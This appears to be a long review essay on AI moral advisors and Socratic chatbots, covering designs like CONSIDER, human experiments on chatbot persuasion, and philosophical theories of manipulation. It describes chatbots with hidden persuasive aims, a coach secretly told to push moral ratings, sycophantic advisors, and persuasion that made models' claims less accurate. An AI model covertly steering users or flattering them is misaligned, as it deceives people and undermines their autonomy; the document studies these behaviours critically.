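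Privacy is another problem, because a system has to know someone's moral views to find conflicts in them. O'Neill and colleagues imagine this information interesting a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, or someone who wonders whether their fiancée thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Privacy also makes selective questioning harder to check, because an outsider needs the same sensitive record to see which conflicts the system left out. Testing the system on invented users avoids this difficulty.

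### Inspiration, authority and moral psychology

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that artificial moral advisors improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, rather than by merely telling them how to act. This fits Socratic designs better than advisory ones, but it fits less well with Lara's hope that people will trust the assistant more than a human teacher, because someone who trusts a questioner that much may hear "Do dogs and pigs really differ?" as a statement that they don't. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that the idea of an artificial moral expert assumes that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it.

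Designing a system to inspire people also doesn't determine what it inspires them to do. A chatbot can move someone to give up pork, or to stop feeling guilty about eating it, without claiming any authority.

Volkman and Gabriels take another reason for caution from Jonathan Haidt's work in psychology. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception and by mutual consent. Most people said it was wrong and then looked for reasons. When their reasons failed, many kept their verdict anyway, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Lara and Deckers's sample questions include "Why? And why?", which for many convictions would soon leave people with nothing more to say. A user might then abandon a sound conviction or make up a bad reason for it. The assistant would have shown only that the user can't explain the conviction, not that the user's views contradict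 each other.

Philosophers also disagree about how closely an advisor should follow its user's existing views. Muriel Leuenberger prefers an advisor that exposes people to competing ideas, because a personalised one may extend their present commitments too cautiously and leave them less room to develop. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agrees that personalisation is open to objection because truths do not all fit into one neat system, but argues that this limits general advisors too. If some values really do conflict, a questioner can show people where, but should not treat every such conflict as a mistake in their thinking. This is another reason to doubt the demand for a single meta-criterion.

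### CONSIDER, an AI that disagrees

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype from Oxford designed for topics such as abortion, immigration and war. People's views on these topics are often part of their identity, and discussing them can end friendships. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues see such disagreements as conflicts between coherent sets of values. Making each person more consistent won't resolve them, so CONSIDER doesn't look for contradictions.

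The design follows John Stuart Mill's reasons for listening to opponents. The opponent may be right, or partly right. Even an opponent who is completely wrong helps people understand their own view, which otherwise turns into what Mill called "dead dogma". None of these benefits requires anyone to change sides. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise counting it as a success when a chatbot's users move towards the middle of a scale. A person who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or have deferred to the machine.

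CONSIDER has five stages, with separate AI agents (versions of Meta's Llama 3) handling different parts:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can confirm or correct.
3. A second agent writes a profile of an opponent, including core values, commitments that are not negotiable, and the main reason for rejecting the user's view.
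4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions, and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about values.
5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how much "epistemic humility" the user showed, and rate how strongly values such as harm and fairness featured.

Writing the opponent's profile before the argument starts is useful because chatbots tend to drift towards the user's opinions and wording. A fixed profile gives the opponent its own position.

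Stage two of CONSIDER asks people to commit to the view that the system is about to challenge. The collective-blame researchers avoided this because they feared that people would feel trapped. The commitment could make CONSIDER's users more stubborn, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list entrenchment among the risks. This matters less than it would in an elenchus because the system isn't trying to change anyone's mind. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also worry that users will gradually adopt the system's summaries as their own beliefs. The confirmation step helps, but someone with only a vague opinion may confirm a tidy version of it because it sounds good.

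At stage three, the model chooses an opponent for the user. A person who supports abortion rights could face a Catholic, a secular philosopher or a disability campaigner, and each would target a different weakness in their position. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the biases of language models may narrow the choice. Showing users several possible opponents would help.

The humility score is a more doubtful feature. The model scores how far the user admitted uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. A user who gets a low score may concede more next time, even when the counterarguments are weak or the user has good reason to be confident.

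Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their discussion produced a list of seven risks, including that people will come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with each other. Nobody has yet measured whether CONSIDER clarifies users' values. The system can't look up evidence, so it may miss false claims that a user makes. Its full prompts and code are public, so outsiders can see its exact instructions.

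### Keeping people uncertain

A questioner could also help people live with a conflict for a while. *Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies for doing so. With D, P and S, a "perspective-multiplying" advisor might describe how a farmer, a vegetarian and a dog owner see the matter. A "tension-preserving" advisor might help the user state the conflict clearly without rushing to resolve it, and a "process-reflecting" one might ask how the user came to hold each view. The controls were an ordinary advisor, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one.

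One language model played the advisor and another played a user with an invented personality, so no people took part. The simulated user discussed an ethical dilemma with the advisor and filled in questionnaires before and after. The six advisors produced recognisably different conversations. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much the simulated users revised their positions.

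The last result suggests that counting changed minds is a poor way to choose between these strategies. But encouraging uncertainty isn't neutral either. It suits a user who has never thought about S before, but a user who has good grounds for D and S should probably draw the conclusion, and an advisor that always keeps the question open would discourage that.

### What simulated users can't show

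Greco and colleagues found that the simulated users behaved differently depending on which model played them. Real people are often divided over a dilemma. Models with downloadable weights reproduced this by giving characters different opinions, while closed models made each character hedge. If 100 people split evenly over a dilemma, the downloadable models would simulate 50 who say yes and 50 who say no, while the closed models would simulate 100 who say that it depends. Both groups have the same average opinion, but a Socratic questioner would have very different conversations with them, because people who hedge say little that can be contradicted.

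How the researchers described the characters also mattered. Plain statements about a character better captured the variety of people's starting positions, while telling the character's story produced more realistic changes of mind, and anyone studying how questioning changes people needs both.

A simulated user has never owned a dog, has no family to answer to after giving up meat, and doesn't lose sleep over a contradiction or feel embarrassed at taking back an answer. Those pressures are central to whether the questioning is manipulative, so only experiments on people can measure them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns more generally that studies relying on simulated users may reach invalid conclusions when the simulation doesn't match how people behave, and that simulations may misrepresent marginalised groups. Researchers are now checking such simulations against records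 of real conversations, but the checks often use language models too. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), models played the users and also labelled their stances and reactions.

Simulated users are much better suited to testing whether a system questions people selectively, because which conflicts it raises is part of the system's own behavior, however unrealistic the users are.

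### The designs compared

| Design | Source of the questions | Treatment of conflicts | Disclosure | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lara and Deckers's assistant | Faults it finds in the user's answer | Points them out and asks for one criterion behind all the user's judgments | States the fault, but not why it chose that one | The user has the first and last word |
| Lara's SocrAI | The same, with tactics learned from experience | May hold back a fault if that teaches better | The user can pause and ask about sources | No human form and no imitation of emotions |
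| Volkman and Gabriels's interlocutors | Several moral traditions | The traditions argue with the user and each other | Each has an openly distinct point of view | Rivals criticise one another, and the user is the final editor |
| Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' CONSIDER | An opponent's profile written by a model | Explores the conflict between the user and the opponent | Prompts and code are public | The user can correct the summary |
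| Greco and colleagues' strategies | One of three ways to sustain uncertainty | Helps the user stay with it | Untested, since the users were simulated | Compared with persuasive and flattering advisors |

Publishing the prompts, as the CONSIDER team did, is the strongest disclosure in the table. It would have exposed the supposedly neutral ethics coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, because the coach's prompt included an instruction to push ratings up or down. But publishing prompts wouldn't reveal a preference that a system learned in training. None of the five designs includes a list of the conflicts that the system found but didn't raise.

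People in crisis shouldn't face this sort of questioning. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which studied different characters for AI moral assistants with 360 participants, recommends that an assistant stop Socratic questioning as soon as it detects a safety risk. If the user may be suicidal, it should switch to a protective role and refer them to a crisis line, whatever they have asked for. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues similarly want future versions of CONSIDER to detect distress and become gentler. These rules about when to leave a conflict in someone's moral views alone would work just as well if users knew about them in advance.

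## Experiments on AI conversations about moral and political questions

Simulated users can't show how questioning by an AI affects people, so researchers have run experiments with human participants. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the experiment closest to a Socratic conversation about morality, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested the supposedly neutral ethics coach that was instructed to push ratings up or down.

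### The ethics coach

Fifty-three people, with an average age of 23, each completed eight rounds. In each round, they read about an event, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and had 13 seconds to rate how immoral it was from 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the event again. In four rounds, the coach discussed the event with them, and in the other four, a second chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the events once more.

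The coach was instructed to restate the event, ask for the reasons behind the rating, offer a comparison and a principle or two, and then raise considerations that favoured the hidden direction. To make someone more lenient, for example, it could ask about the pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the harm could be undone. The coach therefore made arguments as well as asking questions, and its instructions didn't include looking for contradictions.

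These are the average ratings of the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach pushed for a stricter rating | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| The coach pushed for a more lenient rating | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The same people became stricter about some events and more lenient about others, as the coach's instructions required. The push towards leniency had a smaller effect, about 0.4 points here and 0.5 points among all 47 people who came back.

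Their views on punishment changed less consistently. When the coach pushed for leniency, the punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved did not fall significantly. When it pushed for strictness, the increase was significant only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the coach's instructions concerned only immorality, which may explain the difference. Some people may also have changed the number they gave without changing their view of the event very much.

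### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The coach always pushed towards the middle of the scale. That is a problem because extreme ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones even without coaching, a pattern called regression to the mean. Someone who hastily rates an event 3 may rate it 4 next time simply because the first rating was unusually low for them.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the events in the unrelated-chat rounds into those people had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group of ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the coach had pushed did. The difference was significant in both directions, though only just for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence that talking to the coach had an immediate effect.

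The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Two weeks later, the high ratings from the unrelated-chat rounds had fallen on their own, while the ratings the coach had lowered had stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups shrank. The low ratings showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the two-week rating in matched groups, which their check did not do.

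They also used a combined index of persuasion, which was still higher for the coach than for the unrelated chats after two weeks. This index can't correct for regression to the mean, because it scores the two kinds of chat differently. For the coach, it counts any move in the coach's direction as positive, so drift towards the middle counts as persuasion. For the unrelated chats, it counts only upward moves as positive, so drift from above and drift from below partly cancel out.

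The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks also needs caution, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. The largest effect size, for strictness after two weeks, is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. Such figures depend on the formula, and dividing the average change by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives a large effect of about 0.95 at both times.

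The comparison conversations also were not about the events. Thinking for five minutes about why a manager might promote a relative could make anyone's rating less extreme, even without a hidden push. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the event without trying to move the rating toward a target. Better still, the researchers could have randomized the direction of the push for every rating, not only for ratings of exactly 5. Some people who started at 3 would then have talked to a chatbot trying to lower their rating to 2, and regression to the mean would have affected those pushed up and those pushed down equally.

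Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the coach and the other chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to influence them. To find out whether participants noticed, the researchers would have had to ask them what they thought the coach was trying to do.

### Socratic dialogue about guns and abortion

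The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* has much better comparison groups. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a website for public discussion and research on it. The first experiment was about gun rules for people with mental illnesses, and the second covered abortion, handguns and voter ID requirements.

A trial registration that appears to belong to these experiments, Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, describes the groups in the first one:

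| What participants did | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Answered a chatbot's open-ended questions about their argument | Socratic questioning |
| Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view | Thinking about the issue alone |
| Discussed their feelings about the issue with a chatbot | Calming down |
| Had a chatbot correct their grammar | Using an AI and writing more clearly |
| Waited two minutes | The passage of time |

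The Socratic chatbot gave no opinions or answers. In the first experiment, it moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, emotional guidance or grammar correction did. In the second, which compared it only with grammar correction, people with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. These changes in behaviour make it less likely that participants reported more moderate views only to please the researchers.

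The chatbot's Socratic questioning left out the elenchus. It asked people for arguments that supported their position and didn't try to show that their views conflicted. People became more moderate, which one might not expect, since students who list reasons for higher tuition fees seem to become slightly more favourable to them. An analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated because they considered other perspectives more, and not because their arguments got better. However, *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025), by the team that built the site, reports that Socratic dialogue did lead to more thoughtful arguments. Both findings could be true if the arguments improved but the improvement didn't cause the moderation.

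The effect was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views at the start, rarely talked to supporters of the other party, and readily followed cues from political elites. People who seldom hear the other side may benefit most from being questioned, but those who readily follow politicians may also defer to a chatbot, or to what they think is its opinion. The pattern could therefore reflect either reasoning or deference.

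After a month, the effects had lasted only in some cases and had hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed. They would probably have spread more if the conversations had taught people a general habit of examining their views. Participants felt as much in control after Socratic dialogue as after the other activities. This is reassuring about how the experience felt, but people can feel in control of a decision even when someone else has steered it.

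The main measure of success, compromise, also differs from consistency. Braley's registration defines compromise as moving from an extreme position towards the middle. Suppose someone condemns eating dogs, accepts eating pigs and sees no morally relevant difference between them. If they resolve the conflict by concluding that eating pigs is as bad as eating dogs, they become more consistent and more extreme. Someone else might become more moderate about abortion and still hold contradictory views.

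### Deliberative polls as a standard

If moderation isn't a good test of influence, another possibility is to compare a chatbot's influence with that of a process many people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced information, discusses the issue in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organisers survey participants' opinions before and after. The idea is that people don't need to agree on where opinions should end up if they agree that this is a good way to change them.

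The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss a group of these proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The conversations averaged about ten minutes.

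Opinions tended to move the same way as in the polls, both on the political proposals (p = 0.02) and on those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so thinking about the survey or simply chatting with an AI doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

In the polls, opinions on the political proposals were closer together after people deliberated, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the AI conversations, by contrast, opinions were slightly more spread out and the partisan gap was about the same as before. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than human opponents to tell users what they want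 to hear, but they haven't tested this.

Teng's coach shows that a benchmark of this kind can miss a lot. The coach always pushed people towards the middle, which would bring their opinions closer together. On that measure it would look more like a deliberative poll than the six ordinary chatbots do, even though it hid its aim and reversed its arguments depending on whom it was talking to.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction by giving them bad arguments or only one side of the story. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside other tests, and advise against training models to match it. A chatbot could also score well by asking only about the conflicts likely to move users towards the poll's result.

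Another limitation is that a chatbot can only be compared with polls that already exist. The polls used here concerned public policy, and it isn't clear that changes of opinion about tax credits are a good guide to how people should revise their views about eating pigs. Hewitt and colleagues add that experts choose the reading material for the polls, that all their data are American, and that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would.

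### Questions compared with thinking alone

The Stanford result suggests that a chatbot's questions can do more than private reflection, but *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* found no such advantage. The participants believed a conspiracy theory but were not completely sure of it. Some talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their reservations, without offering any facts. Others wrote on their own about either their reasons or their reservations. Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them.

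A fourth group wrote about their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief fell about as much. Inviting doubts thus seems to weaken beliefs whether or not they are true, which is a concern when the questioner can't tell which of a person's views is mistaken. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked people with fairly high initial ratings and there was no comparison group that didn't reflect on anything.

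People who said the accuracy of their belief was extremely important to them did not change it significantly. The researchers suspect that this answer measured how sure people already were. Strong moral convictions may be similarly hard to change, so a questioner might mostly affect views that people already held loosely.

Questions can also make people say they are more open to being wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a trial with 400 people in which a chatbot explained intellectual humility to one group and then asked them Socratic questions about it. Their humility scores rose by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale than the scores of people who had an unrelated conversation, and the difference was the same two weeks later. About 15 per cent of the humility group improved by more than measurement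 error would explain, compared with 5 per cent of the other group.

The trial didn't measure anyone's moral views. Participants had just spent a conversation thinking of situations in which humility is good, so they may have learned which answers sounded good. If the change was real, it could help a person who holds D, P and S admit that one of the three is wrong, but it could also make them give up a view they had good reason to keep.

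### Questions compared with arguments

*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing questioning with arguing. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans talked to a chatbot about a political topic they felt strongly about, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, or about something unrelated. One chatbot argued firmly and directly against their view. Another also argued against it, but asked questions and showed more acceptance of their position.

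Talking to a chatbot that argued against them made people's views less extreme than an unrelated conversation did. The more receptive chatbot also left people with warmer feelings towards their opponents, more intellectual humility and more willingness to talk to the other side again. This is useful for designers because a gentler manner seems to improve how people think about those who disagree with them. But both chatbots gave counterarguments, and the receptive one differed in tone as well as in its questions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the questions.

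Much larger studies suggest that information persuades people better than psychological technique. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked about politics with one of 19 models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out people's own views and experiences before making a case, did significantly worse than those given the simple instruction.

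That is some evidence against the idea that asking people about themselves is especially persuasive. It doesn't bear on the elenchus, because deep canvassing does not depend on exposing a contradiction. The emphasis on information had a drawback, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A questioner who relies on the user's own views has fewer chances to misinform the user. In the first of the three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. That decline makes it more surprising that the coach's effect grew over two weeks.

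Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied what makes these conversations work by removing one element at a time. Their 2,193 participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their belief from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, a chatbot that argued with evidence reduced belief by 10.9 points. A chatbot instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and reduced belief by 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single written message reduced belief by 11.8 points, not much less than the 14.6 points for a full conversation.

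In the first experiment, the researchers also told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the announcement may have weakened the effect, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. An AI with good evidence apparently doesn't need to hide that it is trying to persuade people.

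How far this applies to morality is less clear. Evidence can refute a claim about who planned an attack, but no document shows whether dogs and pigs differ in a way that matters morally. When a Socratic questioner tells someone that D, P and S conflict, the person learns something about their own views. This may persuade them in the way evidence does, or mainly by making them uncomfortable, and we can't tell which from the experiments on conspiracy theories.

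### A trial of exposed contradictions

None of these trials isolates the effect of showing people a contradiction in their own moral views. *Can AI Make a “Thinking Partner” for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026) compares questioning and arguing chatbots on simulated users, and notes that researchers have rarely compared such styles in one controlled study. A trial on people could fill the gap.

Researchers would first ask about D, P and S among many other questions, and record how sure people were of each. They would ask again a week later, to screen out chance conflicts, and invite only those who still held all three. The researchers would then assign the rest at random to one of five groups:

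| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Conflict shown | A chatbot asks about D, P and S, points out that they can't all be true, and asks what the person would change, if anything |
| Conflict not shown | The chatbot asks equally searching questions about each view but never puts the three together |
| Direct argument | The chatbot argues that eating pigs is wrong and doesn't mention the person's other views |
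| Writing alone | The person sees the three views side by side, with a note that they conflict, and writes about them without a chatbot |
| Unrelated chat | The chatbot talks about travel, since cats and dogs would be a poor choice here |

The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of exposing the contradiction. Comparing the first group with the people who wrote alone would show what the chatbot added. The trial should also include other inconsistent sets, some of which people tend to resolve by becoming stricter and others by becoming more relaxed. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of talking about meat for an effect of consistency.

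The researchers would need to measure all three views afterwards, not just whether people had turned against pork. They should also record how confident people are in each view, since someone who drops from 80 to 65 per cent confidence in all three has made those levels of confidence consistent without rejecting any of the views.

The chatbot would randomly vary which of the three views it asked about last, to separate reasoning from pressure. If people are following their reasons, they should tend to give up the view they were least sure of at the start. If they are trying to stay consistent with what they have just said, they should tend to give up whichever view comes last. Both may happen, and the randomization would let researchers estimate how much the order matters.

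Half of the group that sees the conflict would also learn why the chatbot chose it and what others it could have raised. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers a model for this. In one of its studies, some people got no warning before talking to a persuasive AI, some got a general warning, and some also learned that particular AI's motives. If the explanation greatly reduced the effect of seeing the conflict, that would suggest that the effect had depended on people not knowing how the chatbot chose it.

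Afterwards, researchers would ask all participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. A month later, in a separate survey, the researchers would ask about the three views again, along with a case nobody had discussed, such as eating a pet rabbit. People who had found a relevant difference between dogs and pigs should be able to apply it to the new case.

The trial would be large but feasible. Suppose 35 per cent of people become consistent when the chatbot only asks about each view, and 45 per cent do when it shows them the conflict. Detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 375 people per group. The group that sees the conflict needs three times as many, so that each view can come last for 375 people, which brings the total to 2,625. If only a quarter of those surveyed held all three views both times, researchers would have to survey about 10,500 people, roughly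 a seventh of the number in the British study of political persuasion.

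## Where argument ends and manipulation begins

A trial like this could measure how far a conversation changes people's views, but not whether it manipulates them, because a good argument can have a large effect and an attempt at manipulation can fail. Philosophers have several theories of manipulation, and they disagree about whether conversations of this kind are manipulative.

### Four versions of one conversation

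To compare the theories, suppose a user believes that eating dogs is wrong (D), that eating pigs is permissible (P), and that no difference between the animals matters (S). A chatbot discusses these views with the user in one of four ways:

- In the open version, the chatbot explains that the three views can't all be true, and that it raised them because the user had asked about pork. It says that the user could give up P, give up D, name a relevant difference or leave the matter undecided. It asks what speaks for and against each answer, and accepts whichever one the user reaches.
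- In the hidden-target version, the chatbot says the same things but keeps quiet about why it raised the conflict. A group that campaigns against pork runs it, and has told it to raise this conflict only with people who are likely to give up P.
- In the hidden-option version, the campaign is open about its aim, but the chatbot asks only "Which will you change, your view about dogs or your view about pigs?" It never mentions that the user could reject S.
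- In the embarrassment version, the campaign is open about its aim and the chatbot lists every answer. When the user tries to take back S, it replies, "You were sure five minutes ago. Do you always change your mind when an answer gets inconvenient?"

In the last three versions, the user ends up giving up P. The chatbot never states a falsehood in any of them.

### Bypassing reason

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this sets a very high bar. The clearest case would be a subliminal advertisement that worked the way people imagine, making viewers want a Coke with a message too brief to notice. But someone who guilt-trips a friend is also manipulating her, even though she goes on thinking. The user goes on thinking in all four conversations too, so on this theory even the chatbot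 that embarrasses the user isn't manipulating them.

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation can depend on the victim's reasoning. In his main example, a presidential candidate named Jones quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives, although he doubts that God exists. His listeners infer that he is like them, and that this is a reason to vote for him. Jones is manipulating them, and his plan works only because they can draw these inferences.

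Gorin adds a case in which nobody lies, because one could reply that Jones subverts his listeners' reason by giving them a false belief about himself. Jacques believes that God exists, and that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself.

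This case closely resembles an elenchus. Jacques could have decided that life has meaning without God, just as the user could decide that dogs and pigs differ. James relies on knowing which belief Jacques will keep.

James does exploit a belief Jacques would be better off without. To rule that out as well, Gorin imagines a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, wins, and then enacts climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated them, even if the popular policies were the right ones and gave people good reasons to vote for her.

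That seems right, but Green's voters were wrong about what she would do in office, and her arguments are not what misled them. Similarly, the user in the hidden-target version can trust the reasoning about D, P and S, but is missing a fact about who is asking and why.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Another of Gorin's examples fits this definition well. A doctor wants a patient to turn down an expensive treatment, so he tells her that 10 per cent of patients die and doesn't mention that 90 per cent survive. Both figures are true, and she doesn't notice that the wording has changed her decision.

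Nagging is the standard counterexample. A teenager who keeps asking for a new phone hides nothing, and neither does someone who sulks until he gets his way.

On this theory, the hidden-target conversation is manipulative because the user can't see that the chatbot selects people by how they are likely to answer. The hidden-option conversation probably is too, though some users would notice the missing answer. The embarrassment conversation is not, because anyone can tell when a chatbot is trying to shame them.

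A looser version of the theory counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The encyclopedia objects that this would condemn many ordinary moral appeals, such as asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. By that standard, Marius would have been manipulating his mother when he asked what she would want for him if he were at a stranger's door.

### Trickery

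Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. Influence is manipulative if the influencer thinks it will make the other person's state of mind fall short of these ideals. The theory fits Shakespeare's Iago well, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unfounded jealousy. Expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes, can also use the theory because it covers emotions and desires.

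Open pressure is harder to explain on the view that manipulation works by tricking people into mistakes. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Taylor, who hates drinking but lives cheaply in a fraternity house where everybody drinks. He joins in because he feels he must to keep his room. He may well be right, so nobody has tricked him into a mistake. In 2025, Noggle answered cases like this by arguing that pressure also works through a mistake, which is acting against one's own better judgment.

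The theory gives an odd result for the hidden-target conversation. The campaign sincerely thinks that eating pigs is wrong and that D and S are good reasons for thinking so. It is trying to give the user a true belief on good grounds, so it isn't tricking anyone. But if a chicken producer who saw nothing wrong with pork ran the same chatbot to win over pork customers, the same words would be trickery. The campaign would also be tricking the user if it had the chatbot claim to be neutral.

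Some philosophers would judge the user's state of mind by objective standards rather than the chatbot's. We would then have to settle whether eating pigs is wrong before we could tell whether the chatbot had tricked the user.

The hidden-option conversation is trickery, because the campaign knows that the user could reject S and wants the user to overlook that option. The embarrassment version is trickery if the campaign realises that taking back a hasty answer is not shameful. Noggle's later theory also fits the embarrassment version well, because the user suspects that S was wrong but lets it stand to avoid looking evasive, and so fails to act on their better judgment.

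### Pressure

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

Iago is a problem for this theory, because he deceives Othello without pressuring him. Most of its supporters therefore say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow narrowed the claim further and counted pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness in the target.

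Only the embarrassment conversation involves this kind of pressure. The open version may also make the user uncomfortable, but that discomfort comes from the conflict, and the chatbot does nothing to increase it. Rudinow's condition also fits experimental findings that commitment effects seem to be stronger in people with a high preference for consistency. A chatbot that reproached only those users would be playing on a weakness in Rudinow's sense.

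### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk argues that manipulators all choose their method only because they think it will work, not because it will reveal reasons to the other person. One test is whether they would have used a different method if this one had revealed no reasons, and a manipulator would not have. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talking without caring whether what one says is true.

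This explains both nagging and deception, and it also covers cases where the arguments are good. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, makes sound arguments for protecting it and wins office. The arguments do reveal reasons, but the politician would have used a slogan instead if it had won more votes.

The theory seems to count too much as manipulation. A person who wears a smart suit to an interview has chosen it for its effect, and the suit reveals very little about what they are like at work. Klenk could reply that wearing the suit is manipulative but harmless, as manipulation between lovers often is, since whether manipulation is wrong depends on the context.

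Klenk's theory may also cover too little. In Breakey's example, Anna leaves out true facts because she fears they would mislead Bob. She cares a great deal about whether Bob sees what she takes to be the real reasons, so she isn't careless in Klenk's sense. She isn't trying to make him fall short of any ideal either, so Noggle's trickery theory also seems not to cover this rational manipulation.

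On Klenk's account, the hidden-target conversation is manipulative if the campaign would replace the argument with pictures of piglets as soon as the pictures worked better, but not if it insists on good arguments and hides only its name. The hidden-option and embarrassment versions are manipulative because the campaign chose methods that help it win but don't help the user see any reasons.

### Where the theories agree

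| Theory | Open | Hidden target | Hidden option | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Trickery | No | Only if the operator doesn't believe its own conclusion | Yes | Yes, if the operator thinks the shame is undeserved |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carelessness | No, if the chatbot asks its questions for the reasons they reveal | Only if the operator would switch to any method that worked better | Yes | Yes |

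All the theories can accept the open conversation, and none of the other three cases counts as manipulative under every theory. The theories disagree most about the hidden target, which is the case researchers have tested. In the 2026 study of moral ratings, the ethics coach had a hidden target that depended only on the user's starting rating.

One response is to combine theories and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the hidden option and the embarrassment, but it may still exclude a sincere campaign with a hidden target. Shlomo Cohen gives up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on features such as secrecy, the use of psychological vulnerabilities and unwanted effects on the target. Anne Barnhill thinks that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the specific feature people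 object to and asking whether it really is objectionable.

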